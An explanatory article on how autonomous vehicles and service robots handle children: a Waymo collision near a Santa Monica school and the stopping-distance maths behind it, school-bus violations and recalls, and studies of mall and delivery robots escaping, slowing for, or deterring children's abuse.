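NHTSA has since sent Waymo questions, including how often each car has driven through a school zone, how the company maps these zones, and how its software detects children and groups of children. NHTSA also asked for video of the 30 seconds before the contact, along with the paths the software was planning and the movements it was predicting. That material should show whether the car slowed down for the queue. The published text of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers.

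Neither agency appears to have published a finding yet. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed, so the figure of under 6 mph still comes only from Waymo. The modelled 14 mph is harder to check. When the investigation opened, Wessling (2026) noted in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* that Waymo had released no video of the collision.

### The distance a car needs

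A car covers some distance before its brakes come on and some more while it slows down:

*distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)*

Suppose a child becomes visible 5 metres ahead, the brakes come on 0.3 seconds later, and the car then slows by 7 m/s every second. These figures are assumptions, not measurements from Santa Monica. At 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, the car travels 2.3 metres before the brakes come on and needs another 4.1 metres to stop. Only 2.7 metres remain, so it hits the child at about 10 mph.

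| Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mph | 2.8 m | Stops in time |
| 14 mph | 4.7 m | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | 5.2 m | 4 mph |
| 17 mph | 6.4 m | 10 mph |
| 20 mph | 8.4 m | 15 mph |
| 25 mph | 12.3 m | 23 mph |

The car has to be travelling below about 14.6 mph to stop in time. Slowing by only 2 mph, from 17 to 15, before the child appears reduces the impact speed by 6 mph, because the car covers less ground before it starts braking and has less speed to lose.

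Faster reactions help less. If the delay fell from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds, the car could stop in time from just under 16 mph. With no delay, it could stop in time from just under 19 mph, so a car passing hidden gaps at 25 mph couldn't stop in time even if it reacted instantly.

The same formula, applied to Waymo's own figures, gives a rough estimate of how much sooner the car braked than the model driver. With 7 m/s² of braking, the car would take 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the model driver would take 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The car therefore braked over 2.3 metres more, which at 17 mph means that it started about 0.3 seconds sooner.

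If the car's own delay was also 0.3 seconds, the girl became visible about 5.9 metres ahead. The car could have stopped within that distance from about 16 mph, and the model driver, who reacts more slowly, from about 13 mph. A person who passed the queue at 13 mph would therefore have done better than the Waymo did.

These results assume a braking rate and a delay, though moderate changes to either make little difference. Real brakes also take time to reach full force, so the 1 mph gap between 17 and 16 mph is only approximate. But if Waymo's figures are right, its car could probably have avoided the girl by going a little slower.

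### Placing an imagined child behind the SUV

A planner that reacts only to detected people treats the space behind an SUV as empty. One alternative is to put imagined pedestrians, often called phantoms, into the spaces the sensors can't see. The planner could work like this:

1. The software marks which parts of the street its sensors can see and which parts vehicles, walls or hedges hide.
2. It places a phantom at the edge of each hidden area near the car's route and gives it a speed, such as 3 m/s for a running child.
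3. For each phantom, it calculates how far away the car would be when a real child in that position came into view.
4. It limits the car's speed so that the car could stop within that distance.
5. It repeats the calculation many times a second, and removes a phantom once the sensors can see that nobody is there.

The distance in step 3 depends on the angle of view. Imagine a line along the sides of the queuing vehicles that face the car. A child is standing in a gap, *e* metres behind that line and *p* metres beyond the SUV that hides her. If a sensor on the car's front bumper is *c* metres out from the line, it first sees her at a distance of

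*sight distance = p × (1 + c ÷ e)*

With *p* = 1 metre, *e* = 0.5 metres and *c* = 2 metres, the sensor can detect her from 5 metres away. If the car moves one metre further from the queue, *c* becomes 3 metres and the sight distance grows to 7 metres. With the same delay and braking as before, the car can then stop from almost 18 mph instead of just under 15. Moving over can therefore do as much good as slowing down by 3 mph, without adding to the journey time.

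Moving away isn't always possible, though. On 24th Street the queue was on the Waymo's left, so moving right would have brought the car closer to the kerb, where another child might have been waiting.

The designer also has to decide where to put the phantom, because its position changes the safe speed given by the formula. If the child keeps half a metre from the SUV's bumper instead of a metre, the original sight distance halves to 2.5 metres, and the car has to slow to about 9 mph. If she is right up against the bumper, the sight distance is close to zero, and no speed is low enough. If the designer assumes the worst about every hidden space, the car hardly moves, just as it does when it has to avoid a visible person's whole reachable set.

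The car can narrow down where a hidden child might be by remembering what its sensors detected a moment ago. If they had a clear view of a gap half a second ago and it was empty, a child running at 3 m/s can have got at most 1.5 metres into it. The software can then rule out a child in the middle of a wide gap, although someone could still step out of a car door inside the hidden area, as the girl in Santa Monica did before she crossed.

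A phantom planner also has to assume that the car will brake as soon as a child comes into view, even if she is standing still. If the car delays braking until she runs, its safe speed is lower. But braking immediately means braking hard for many children who were never going to cross, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky if another car is close behind.

### Deciding where the delay is worth it

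Slowing down for hidden children adds little time on one street but a lot over a whole journey. Driving 200 metres past a school takes 32 seconds at 14 mph, compared with 26 at 17 mph and 18 at 25 mph. Over a 5-kilometre trip without stops, driving at 14 mph instead of 25 would add almost 6 minutes to a journey of 7.5 minutes. Most residential streets have parked cars along much of their length, so a planner that slowed the car equally for every gap between them would cause close to that much delay.

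The planner therefore needs an estimate of how likely a child is to be behind a particular obstacle. Suppose, as an invented example, that a child runs out in front of one passing car in a million on an ordinary street, and one in 10,000 outside a school at drop-off time. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph delays each car by about 6 seconds. For each child who runs out, the total delay across all cars is about 17 hours outside the school and about 70 days on the ordinary street.

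Even 70 days of total delay might be worth it to avoid hitting a child, since each car loses only 6 seconds. But the example shows why a company willing to slow its cars anywhere should start near schools.

Most signs that children are nearby are easy to detect. A map can include a school's location and hours, and the car has a clock. Its cameras can detect a crossing guard, a group of children or a line of cars with people getting out. A planner could use each sign to raise the estimated chance that a hidden space contains a child, then set the car's speed accordingly. Because these signs tend to occur together, the third or fourth should raise the estimate less than the first. For example, a crossing guard outside a school at half past eight adds little information once the planner has accounted for the place and time.

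These signs are also useful because they appear early. The girl was visible for perhaps less than a second before the impact, but the car had the school's location and the time of day before it turned into the street. It had just stopped outside the school to let somebody out.

The robotaxi was also empty, so the usual objection to driving slowly, that passengers won't put up with it, hardly applies. I see no strong reason for an empty car to pass a school queue at 17 mph rather than 13, though the slower speed might frustrate a driver behind and would take up a few seconds of the car's working time. Waymo could have its empty cars drive more slowly near schools without first solving the harder problem of how much delay its customers will accept.

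Signs that children are nearby can be false or missing. A map may not include a holiday camp that uses the school building in July, and children run out from behind parked cars on streets with no school. So the planner should keep some phantoms (hypothetical unseen children) everywhere and use the signs to decide how much slower to go, as it would use an estimate of age for a child it can see.

### School buses, where the law has already decided

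In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until the signals are off. On an undivided road, this includes drivers coming the other way. Children may be crossing in front of the bus, where drivers can't see them, and the law removes much of the need to judge whether a child is there.

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to break this rule. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, attributes the problem to a software feature that kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this problem until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

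A prediction about the bus overrode a rule that exists because drivers can't predict what the children will do. The more general mistake was to weigh the goal of staying out of the way against the goal of staying stopped. A planner can avoid this by ruling out actions that break the rule before it compares the rest.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past its stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a formal recall on 10 December, reporting 12 related citations and no collisions.

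Some of the violations nearly caused a collision. A letter from the Austin school district, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), describes a Waymo that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was "still in the road". The recall report notes that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing. But a bus hides children from the sensors, as the Suburban did, so detection is least reliable in the situations where it matters most that the car stops for the bus.

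The violations continued after the update, and Austin had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The district asked Waymo to suspend service while buses were loading and unloading, and said the company refused. Education Week (2026) reported that the count had reached 23 by late January.

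One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo approaching a bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

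The software had done the right thing until a person gave it the wrong answer. It makes sense to let a remote assistant help when a car is stuck, for instance behind a broken-down bus whose stop arm won't retract. But a wrong "no" from the assistant is far more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because the car may hit a child instead of just waiting longer than necessary. A safer procedure would let the car proceed only if the assistant's "no" matched what the car's cameras showed, or if a second person confirmed it.

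Riggs told KQED that Waymo's cars were not entirely at fault in every Austin case, and that software patches should stop the fleet from repeating an error. The January case fits both points, because the recall had addressed a different fault. It also means fixing one cause doesn't guarantee that the cars will obey the rule.

NHTSA is now examining whether the fix was good enough. On 6 November 2026 it replaced its earlier inquiry with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) also reports.

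That may be less bad than it sounds, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period since then is much longer. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the two months before the update and 20 in the ten months after it, two-thirds would have happened after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 60%. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so nobody outside the agency and the company can work out the real rates.

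Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. This is encouraging because the period includes several months of school. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, and not every bus has a camera on its stop arm.

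## Should a robot keep away from children?

A self-driving car has to stay on the road, so it can only respond to a child by slowing down, stopping or moving over a little. A mall robot can also turn round and leave. After children in Osaka blocked and hit Robovie and ignored its polite requests to move, Brščić and colleagues gave the robot a planner that steers it away from places where abuse is likely.

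### How the escape planner chooses a route

The planner simulates what would happen to the robot at each of several places it could go next:

1. The system tracks the people around the robot and classes anyone shorter than 1.38 metres as a child. That is about the average height of a ten-year-old.
2. It lists possible destinations, including busy areas and places near parents.
3. For each destination, it runs 50 simulations of the next 60 seconds. A statistical model supplies the chance that the simulated children abuse the robot.
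4. It averages the robot's speed over the 50 simulations, and the robot heads for the destination with the highest average.

The robot's speed works as a measure of trouble because the robot hardly moves when children are blocking it. IEEE Spectrum explains that the robot heads for crowds and taller people so that an adult will be there to intervene.

Suppose the robot can either carry on down a quiet corridor or turn towards a busy food court. In the corridor, children block it in 20 of the 50 simulations, where it averages 100 mm/s. It averages 500 mm/s in the other 30, so its expected speed is 340 mm/s. In the food court, children block it in only 5 of the 50 simulations, where it again averages 100 mm/s. The crowd holds it to 400 mm/s in the other 45, so its expected speed is 370 mm/s, and it chooses the food court. With only 50 simulations, the planner can't reliably tell such close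 options apart. If those were the true rates of blocking, a fresh set of simulations would favour the corridor about one time in six.

The height rule also misclassifies some people. A tall eleven-year-old counts as an adult, so the robot may head towards a group it should avoid. Someone in a wheelchair will often count as a child, so the robot may keep away from them needlessly.

### How likely is abuse?

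The statistical model uses the number of other children present and how long the interaction has lasted:

*log-odds of abuse = 0.5935 × other children + 0.003218 × seconds − 3.084*

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of abuse divided by the chance of no abuse. To turn them back into a probability:

*P(abuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))*

When one other child is present and 30 seconds have passed, the log-odds are 0.594 + 0.097 − 3.084 = −2.394, and the probability is 0.084. The paper by Brščić and colleagues gives 0.048 for this case, which is the formula's result with no other children. The discrepancy is probably a slip in the example, but if the robot's software counted the children differently from the formula, every estimate would be off by one child.

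| Other children | After 30 seconds | After 4 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 5 | 50% | 66% |

Each extra child multiplies the odds of abuse by 1.8, the same increase as from three more minutes with the robot. The robot therefore lowers its risk more by leaving a group than by cutting short an encounter with one or two children.

The formula has no term for parents, even though a parent's absence was one of the clearest signs of trouble in the mall. The Osaka observations behind it also contained only 19 abusive interactions. A robot can use the formula to rank situations, so that it leaves a group of five children sooner than a single child, but the difference between 23% and 30% means little.

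### Eighty minutes of testing

Brščić and colleagues then ran the robot among real children for 40 minutes with its ordinary planner and 40 minutes with the escape planner.

| | Ordinary planner | Escape planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approaches | 31 | 26 |
| Approaches with abuse | 7 (23%) | 1 (4%) |
| Robot's mean speed | 261 mm/s | 321 mm/s |

The apparently large fall in abuse is based on eight incidents. The researchers' chi-squared test gave a p-value below .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. That test is an approximation that statisticians generally distrust when any expected count is below 5. Here, if the planners made no difference, the expected numbers of abusive approaches would be 4.4 and 3.6. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need the approximation, gives a two-sided p-value of about .06.

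The difference between p-values of .04 and .06 is unimportant. A more serious problem is that one more abusive approach with the escape planner would have raised the chi-squared p-value to about .12. The results are compatible with abuse rates anywhere from 11% to 40% for the ordinary planner and from 1% to 19% for the escape planner.

Even those ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat each approach as independent. Children arrive in groups, and if one rowdy group accounted for several of the seven incidents, the ordinary planner may look worse only because it happened to be running when that group arrived.

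So the planner probably reduces abuse, but nobody knows by how much. A better trial wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers would need about 200 approaches with each planner to detect a fall in the abuse rate from 20% to 10%. If children approached as often as they approached Robovie, that would take about five hours per planner, or somewhat longer to allow for children arriving in groups.

A faster robot also doesn't necessarily patrol more. Over 40 minutes, the robot would travel about 770 metres at 321 mm/s, compared with about 630 metres at 261 mm/s. But if a security robot covers the extra 140 metres while retreating from the toy shop, it patrols less despite travelling further.

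The number of approaches fell only from 31 to 26, which could easily be chance. Most children who wanted to reach the robot evidently still did. Any effect the escape planner had seems to have come mainly from changing what happened after they arrived.

### The case for keeping away

Abuse tends to build up as other children join in, so it makes sense for the robot to leave before they arrive. By the formula, a robot with one child beside it after 30 seconds has a 5% chance of being abused. With six children beside it, the chance is 50%.

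Leaving also works without the child's cooperation. A two-year-old may not understand a spoken request, and a seven-year-old who is enjoying the game may understand it and stay anyway. In both cases the robot can leave if it has a clear way out.

Keeping away also protects the child from accidents, such as a 136-kilogram patrol robot running over a toddler's foot. When a robot's job doesn't involve children, as with one that mops floors, avoiding them is the safest option, and a detour only means that it cleans a patch of floor ten minutes later.

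A parent might plausibly step in, but this is less certain, because the parents in Osaka may not have been what protected the robot. The children who came with them may simply have been younger and in smaller groups. If so, driving up to someone else's parent will do little to calm a group of eight-year-olds who came on their own.

### What it costs

Children can easily control a robot that leaves whenever they gather. Once they learn that four of them can send a security robot away, they can keep it out of any part of the mall they like. This also obstructs the robot, but the planner's speed measure wouldn't detect it because the robot keeps moving.

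The planner also avoids many harmless children. Even with the ordinary planner, 24 of the 31 approaches involved no abuse. The formula gives a 77% chance that a child with three others after 30 seconds will do nothing wrong.

How much it matters if a robot avoids children depends on its job. Nobody loses much if a mopping robot does so, but a robot that gives directions would drive away from a lost six-year-old who needs its help. In Osaka, children were about nine times as likely as adults to stop for the robot, so avoiding them means avoiding most of the people who want to use it. A mall that bought such a robot to serve the public would be excluding people by height, including some wheelchair users.

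Heading for parents may reduce the risk to the robot from eight-year-olds but increase the risk to toddlers. The children closest to their parents are mostly the youngest, who are the least likely to organise a blockade and the easiest to injure, as the accident to the 16-month-old in California showed. A busy area also gives the robot more people to avoid and makes it more likely to freeze.

Involving parents also gives them work to do. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University spent 25 hours watching small delivery robots on the pavements of Pittsburgh. In one encounter, a mother told her children not to touch a robot because it wasn't theirs, and ushered them forward. They stayed where they were, and walked on only after about another minute and a second request. The mother was attentive and the children were well behaved, but the encounter was still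 a nuisance for her. A robot that deliberately brings its problems to parents will cause more such encounters.

These problems all arise because the planner maximises the robot's speed, so it protects children only when doing so happens to keep the robot moving. A designer could change what the planner maximises by deducting 100 mm/s for each expected close pass by a toddler. In the earlier example, suppose the food court route allows 370 mm/s with an average of 0.5 close passes, and a third route allows 350 mm/s with 0.1. The food court then scores 320 and the third route scores 340, so the robot takes the third route. A similar deduction for time away from its post would stop the robot from abandoning its work too readily. Choosing the size of these deductions is difficult, but leaving them out is the same as setting them to zero.

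### Does driving away start a chase?

A child may take a robot's retreat as an invitation to play. In *GoBot Go!*, Morales Mayoral, Helmi and colleagues relied on this to get young children to exercise. GoBot is a wheeled robot in a foam-padded cage. In one mode, it turns 180 degrees and drives off whenever an object comes within about 15 centimetres. *Robottheory Fitness*, an earlier paper on the same sessions, describes the aim as "enticing them to move in pursuit of the robot".

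Eight children aged 2 and 3 played in a room with a robot called GoBot once a week for eight weeks. When GoBot was programmed to drive away from them, the children moved more (p = .048) and stayed closer to it (p = .033) than when it was present but inactive. The increase in movement showed no sign of wearing off over the eight weeks.

The GoBot study comes closest to measuring whether retreating attracts children, but while GoBot drove itself, an operator also set off its lights, sounds and bubbles to draw the children in. In another mode, the operator steered GoBot round the room in circles, squares and other shapes, again with lights, sounds and bubbles. The children stayed about as close to it in that mode, and there was no significant difference in how much they moved. They may therefore have been attracted to a moving robot that blows bubbles, whether or not it was retreating. However,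 with only eight children, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two modes.

Bubbles are a strong lure. In *Let Them Have Bubbles!*, Helmi, Noregaard and colleagues filmed six children between 1 and 6 years old with a similar robot, which an operator drove. A child moved towards the robot within two seconds after 85% of its bubble displays, but after only 29% of the times when it simply moved. That 29% is an overall figure, which fell from 57% in the first session to 19% in the third. The two oldest children, in the group aged 4 to 7, accounted for only 16% of the times a child approached after the robot simply moved. Some of the 29% is probably coincidence, but the paper doesn't report how often children moved towards the robot when it had done nothing.

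It is unclear how the playroom results apply to a mall. Many children in a mall are meeting the robot for the first time, when its movement attracts them most. But the children who seriously abused Robovie and agreed to an interview were 5 to 9 years old, and the older children in the playroom were the least interested in a robot that only moved.

No published study seems to have measured children chasing a robot in a public place. Brščić and colleagues counted approaches and abuse, so they would probably have counted a child who ran after Robovie laughing, without blocking or touching it, as a harmless approach. Their results suggest that the escape planner didn't regularly start chases that ended in violence, because there was only one abusive approach in 40 minutes with the planner.

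The robot can't outpace a small child. At 0.32 m/s with a three-metre start, it travels about 1.2 metres before a child walking at 1.1 m/s catches up with it. Reaching a parent ten metres away would take it half a minute. It can therefore escape only if the child isn't very interested or if it leaves before the child is close.

Timing probably also affects whether a chase starts. GoBot spun round only when something came within arm's reach, much as a child does in a game of tag. The child can see that the robot turned because of them, and will want to make it happen again. A planner that looks a minute ahead can change the robot's course while the child is still several metres away, so the turn may look like part of an ordinary patrol. Researchers could test this by having the robot randomly turn early, turn late or carry on, and counting how many children run after it.

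For now, designers should assume that a child may follow a robot anywhere. In a mall, the robot should therefore not retreat towards an escalator or through a queue of people carrying hot drinks. On a pavement, a delivery robot should never cross the road to escape from children.

### Keeping away, slowing down and standing still

A designer can have the robot slow down or stop near children instead of leaving. Each response deals with different hazards.

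| Hazard | Keeping away | Slowing down | Standing still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot drives into a child | Less likely, unless it meets other children on the way | Less harmful, and easier to avoid | Removed |
| A child runs into the robot | Less likely, unless the child gives chase | Slightly less harmful | Remains |
| Children push, climb on or hit the robot | Probably less likely | Remains | Possibly more likely |
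| Children obstruct the robot | Less likely, but it may abandon its task | Remains | The robot gives in at once |
| The robot gets in other people's way | Depends on the route | Somewhat | Yes, on a narrow path |

Slowing the robot helps most when the child is standing still. If a robot moving at 1 m/s slows to 0.3 m/s before it hits a stationary toddler, the impact energy falls by 91%. If the child is running towards the robot at 3 m/s, the same change reduces their combined speed only from 4 m/s to 3.3 m/s, and the energy by about a third. Even if the robot stops completely, the child still hits it at 3 m/s.

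That is about the speed at which Paez-Granados and Billard found serious risks to a small child. Their safer limit of about 1.5 m/s also combines the speeds of the robot and the child. A running child exceeds it even if the robot is standing still, so limiting the robot's speed cannot keep such a collision below it.

Padding removes some of the remaining risk. In Paez-Granados and Billard's computer model, a rubber surface cut the peak acceleration of the child's head by up to 82% compared with harder plastics. Making the robot lighter helps only if it ends up below 20 kilograms, because above that its mass hardly affects the risk of head injury.

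Their model also predicts that a robot moving at 0.15 m/s could concuss a child under 18 kilograms if it hit the child's head. The accompanying chart assumes that the pedestrian is walking at 1.5 m/s. If the same assumption applies to the concussion figure, most of the impact speed would come from the child's walking, not the robot. In the actual crash tests, a robot hitting a stationary dummy's head at 1 m/s produced a very low score on the standard measure of head injury.

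Falls are harder to make safe. The child dummy hit the ground hard enough to cause a serious head injury in 7 of 14 trials, and the severity didn't depend much on how fast the robot was moving. A dummy can't put out its hands or regain its balance, so real children would probably do better. Still, a slower robot protects a child from this injury mainly by not knocking them over.

A robot that stands still can't run into a child, and stopping is usually the right response when a child is within reach. But it also makes it easier for children to get at the robot. The Pittsburgh robot that delayed the mother had stopped because her family was in front of it, and the researchers note that it had "inadvertently made itself more available" to the children.

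In another encounter there, two young brothers found a robot that had backed up against a wall. One of them thought it was dead, and they pushed and pulled it about 60 centimetres. Then they ran to a second robot, which also stopped, and pressed their hands against it while asking whether it could see them. An employee came over after a minute or two. *Sharing the Sidewalk* notes that the boys could have been hurt, although these robots weighed only about 15 kilograms unloaded. A much heavier robot would be harder for children to move, but more dangerous to them if it tipped over.

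A stopped robot also gets in the way of people who have no interest in it. In Pittsburgh, the mother, her four children and the robot blocked the pavement. At the airport where Brown and colleagues filmed cleaning robots, a sudden stop could make people nearby stop too, because they couldn't tell whether the robot was waiting for them. Slowing down earlier avoids some of this. A robot that brakes gently from 1 m/s over two seconds needs a metre to stop, and people can see what it is doing.

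Most encounters don't require any of these responses for long. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) filmed about 12 hours of delivery robots at work in two English towns. Young children excitedly inspected some robots and blocked their way, but most people paid the robots little attention. The researchers tried to avoid filming children, so their recordings can't show how often children caused trouble.

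A robot that has to work near children can use the three responses in sequence. It can choose a quieter route while the children are still several metres away, slow down if they come closer, and stop when they are within reach. Stopping is the weak point, because children can keep the robot from moving for as long as they find it entertaining.

A robot can make abuse less entertaining by taking away whatever the children are enjoying. *Designing Shelly* describes a tortoise-like robot that responds to abuse by pulling its head and limbs into its shell and not interacting with anyone for a while. When it stayed in its shell for a suitable length of time, children abused it less and were not put off playing with it. A delivery robot could also stop responding, but it would still block the pavement.

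## What works when a robot stays and responds?

Before settling on the escape planner, Brščić and colleagues tried to persuade the children in Osaka to let Robovie pass. Polite, strong and emotional wording all failed. They also had the robot keep moving and push its way through, but the children pushed back and found that pressing its bumper switch made it stop.

A bumper switch stops a robot that runs into somebody, and it responds the same way whether a child pushes it or the robot hits a child's shin. If a designer disabled it so that the robot could push back against children, a toddler the robot hit would lose that protection too. A force that moves a determined eight-year-old will also easily knock over a two-year-old.

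A robot that stays can act angry, stop playing, appeal to adults nearby, carry a warning sign or try to seem more authoritative. Researchers have tested all five responses, but only two of them on children.

| Response | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting angry | 23 children aged 7 to 9 | How often and for how long they blocked a robot |
| Stopping play | Groups of children | How much they abused a tortoise-like robot |
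| Appealing to bystanders | 48 adults | Whether they helped a toy robot |
| Warning signs | People in a virtual-reality scene | How they said they would behave |
| Seeming authoritative | 942 people aged 15 to 74 | Whether they agreed to a robot's requests in a video |

### Three kinds of anger

Early tour-guide robots made angry faces at people who kept standing in their way. One team reported anecdotally that boys who were rough with its robot calmed down when it acted angry, while other emotional displays tended to make things worse.

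Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, tested whether a robot can stop abuse early by expressing anger. They focused on one child blocking a robot, because abuse is very hard to stop once several children have joined in. They showed ten members of their own laboratory videos from the Osaka mall and asked how they would behave in the robot's place. The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers turned into behaviours for Robovie.

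In *furious* anger, the robot turned left and right on the spot, swung its arm as if to shake the child off, and spoke louder, faster and at a higher pitch ("Get out of the way, now!"). In *quiet* anger, it looked down, swung its arm as though clenching a fist, and complained in a louder but deeper voice. In *scolding* anger, it pointed at the child and gave a lecture about bullying. The researchers made the lecture a little too difficult for a child so that the robot would seem intelligent, because an earlier experiment had found that adults were less willing to destroy a robot that seemed intelligent.

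The robot didn't lose its temper all at once. Its software kept an anger score between 0 and 100:

*score rises by 2 points per second while someone blocks the robot*

*score falls by 0.5 points per second while nobody does*

The robot made only polite requests below 65 points, showed mild anger from 65, and showed strong anger from 95. If the score started at zero, a child would have had to block the robot for 32.5 seconds to see mild anger and 47.5 seconds to see strong anger.

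The robot shows anger quickly. The average harmless interaction in the Osaka mall lasted 40 seconds, and a visitor who stood in front of the robot for that long would have seen mild anger. Nishiwaki and colleagues chose these speeds to keep the experiment short. For real use, they recommend a slower build-up, with anger only for children who persistently ignore polite requests.

The score's slow fall would cause more trouble in a mall than its fast rise. A score of 100 takes 70 seconds to drop below 65, and the robot keeps one score for everyone. Anyone who stepped in front of it during those 70 seconds would get an angry reaction, even if the child who raised the score had already left. If people were in the way for more than a fifth of the time, the score would rise overall, so on a crowded Saturday the robot would end up reacting angrily to shoppers who were only queuing. A separate score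 for each person would fix this, provided the robot could keep track of who was who.

### What the children did

It is awkward to get children to block a robot on demand four times in a row. Each child did arithmetic for six minutes, then took a six-minute "break" in a room where Robovie was patrolling. An adult helper stood in front of the robot to show what it did and invited the child to try. Once the child had seen how the robot reacted to being blocked for a while, the helper sat down in a corner and let the child choose whether to carry on. If the child wasn't interacting with the robot three or five minutes into the session, the helper encouraged them.

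Every child went through this with a robot that showed no anger and with each of the three angry ones. All four were the same Robovie with a different hat and name tag. The researchers varied the order from child to child and counted only what happened while the helper was sitting down.

| | No anger | Furious | Quiet | Scolding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children who called the robot angry | 4 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
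| Children who called it scary | 0 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Children who called it kind or polite | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of obstructions, compared with no anger | – | p = .011 | p = 1 | p = .158 |

With the robot that showed no anger, a child blocked it 4.65 times on average. With the furious one the average was 2.91, a fall of 37%. Quiet and scolding anger had no significant effect. (The overall test across the four conditions has an F value and a p-value that don't fit each other in the published paper, so the comparison between furious and no anger is the result to rely on.)

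The total time that children spent blocking the robot did not change significantly for any kind of anger. Total time matters more to an operator than the number of blockings, because a robot that children block three times for 40 seconds each loses as much time as one they block five times for 24 seconds each. The average total was somewhat lower with the furious robot, but a few children, the ones a mall operator most needs to stop, ignored its anger and blocked it for very long periods.

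At the other extreme, four children spent less than ten seconds blocking the robot across all four sessions. They needed no deterrent and would probably never have bothered a robot in public.

Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it was scary, but they didn't measure fear directly. The interviews only weakly support this explanation. Nine children called the furious robot scary and seven said the same of the scolding one, a small difference given that only the furious robot had a clear effect. It is also possible that scolding has a small effect that couldn't be detected with only 23 children.

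Fear also competed with curiosity. Thirteen of the 23 children said the robot's behaviour made them curious or amused them. One found it scary "but I wanted to hear what the robot would say", and another felt sorry for the robot but put curiosity first. An angry robot does more interesting things than a polite one, so the display partly works against its purpose. This problem may get worse when children meet the same robot every week and learn that nothing follows the shouting. One child had already noticed that "robots do not hit, but a person might".

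A more basic weakness of the experiment is that an adult had asked the children to get in the way. Children who would never have blocked a robot on their own may have been doing as they were told, and an obedient child is easier to deter than one who is enjoying a game. The researchers reply that children in the mall also tended to start after seeing somebody else do it, and that most of the children ignored the helper once he had sat down. Both points are fair, but the helper in the laboratory was one quiet adult, while an average of nearly five other children were around during the abusive interactions in Osaka. A group of friends might take a robot's shouting as a dare.

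Many of the children also walked closely behind or beside the robot while it patrolled, which its designers hadn't planned for. The software only treated standing in front as obstruction, so the robot never reacted. For a heavy robot this is also a safety problem, because when it turns it could easily hit a child walking close beside it.

### Taking the fun away

An angry robot gives a child more to watch. Shelly, the tortoise-like robot that hides in its shell when somebody hits, kicks or lifts it, gives the child less. Ku, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Shelly*, report that the hiding reduces abuse if it lasts the right length of time. The times they tried are in IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing*:

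| Time in the shell | What the children did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 seconds | Abused the robot more, because making it hide was a reward |
| 14 seconds | Abused it significantly less than when it never hid |
| 28 seconds | Got bored and left |

A punishment can increase the behaviour it punishes if the child enjoys the robot's reaction more than they mind the lost play. As an invented example, suppose a child enjoys watching Shelly duck into its shell as much as 10 seconds of ordinary play. If Shelly then hides for 7 seconds, the child gains the equivalent of 3 seconds of play by hitting it. If it hides for 14 seconds, the child loses the equivalent of 4 seconds. At 28 seconds the child loses even more, but a single curious slap also stops the game for everybody for nearly half a minute, and they find something else to do.

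How long a robot should hide probably depends on how entertaining its reaction is. A robot with a more dramatic way of hiding would need to hide for longer, so a designer can't assume that 14 seconds will suit a different robot.

Other children help stop the hitting, the reverse of what happened around Robovie. Shelly is big enough for five to seven children to play with at once. If one of six children hits it, that child enjoys the reaction, but all six lose 14 seconds of play. Jason Choi, one of Shelly's designers, told IEEE Spectrum that the other children often complained and ended up restraining the one who was hitting. Some who had met Shelly before introduced it to newcomers as a robot "that you shouldn't hit but pet".

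The researchers told the children beforehand that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it, so the study tested a rule the children already knew. The result may not hold for a patrol robot, which can't brief every child who walks into a mall. IEEE Spectrum also doesn't report how many children took part or how far the abuse fell, so the result can't be compared with the 37% for furious anger.

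Still, children say they abuse robots out of curiosity and enjoyment, and withdrawing attention suits those motives better than showing anger does. Choi suggests that a service robot could greet people warmly in normal use and stop greeting them when someone abuses it. AROUND, an earlier robot from the same company, made warning sounds instead, but these did not reduce abuse effectively.

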